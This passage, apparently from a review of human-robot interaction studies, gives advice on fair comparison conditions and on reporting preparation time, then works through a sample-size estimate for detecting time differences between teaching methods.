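Studies should also test each method in its best version. Comparison questions should be chosen by information gain and prepared in advance, since beating only random questions or a 45-second wait is weak evidence for a language method. Studies should report preparation time in a separate column so that readers can divide it by their expected number of users. If the robot interprets inputs differently in one condition, as in the ASQ study, another condition should use the new interpretation without the extra channel.

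Such a trial would need more people than most of these studies had. Suppose two methods differ by three minutes on average, and the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of six minutes. The trial would then need just over 30 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 12 participants, the average difference would have to be about five minutes for the same chance of detecting it.
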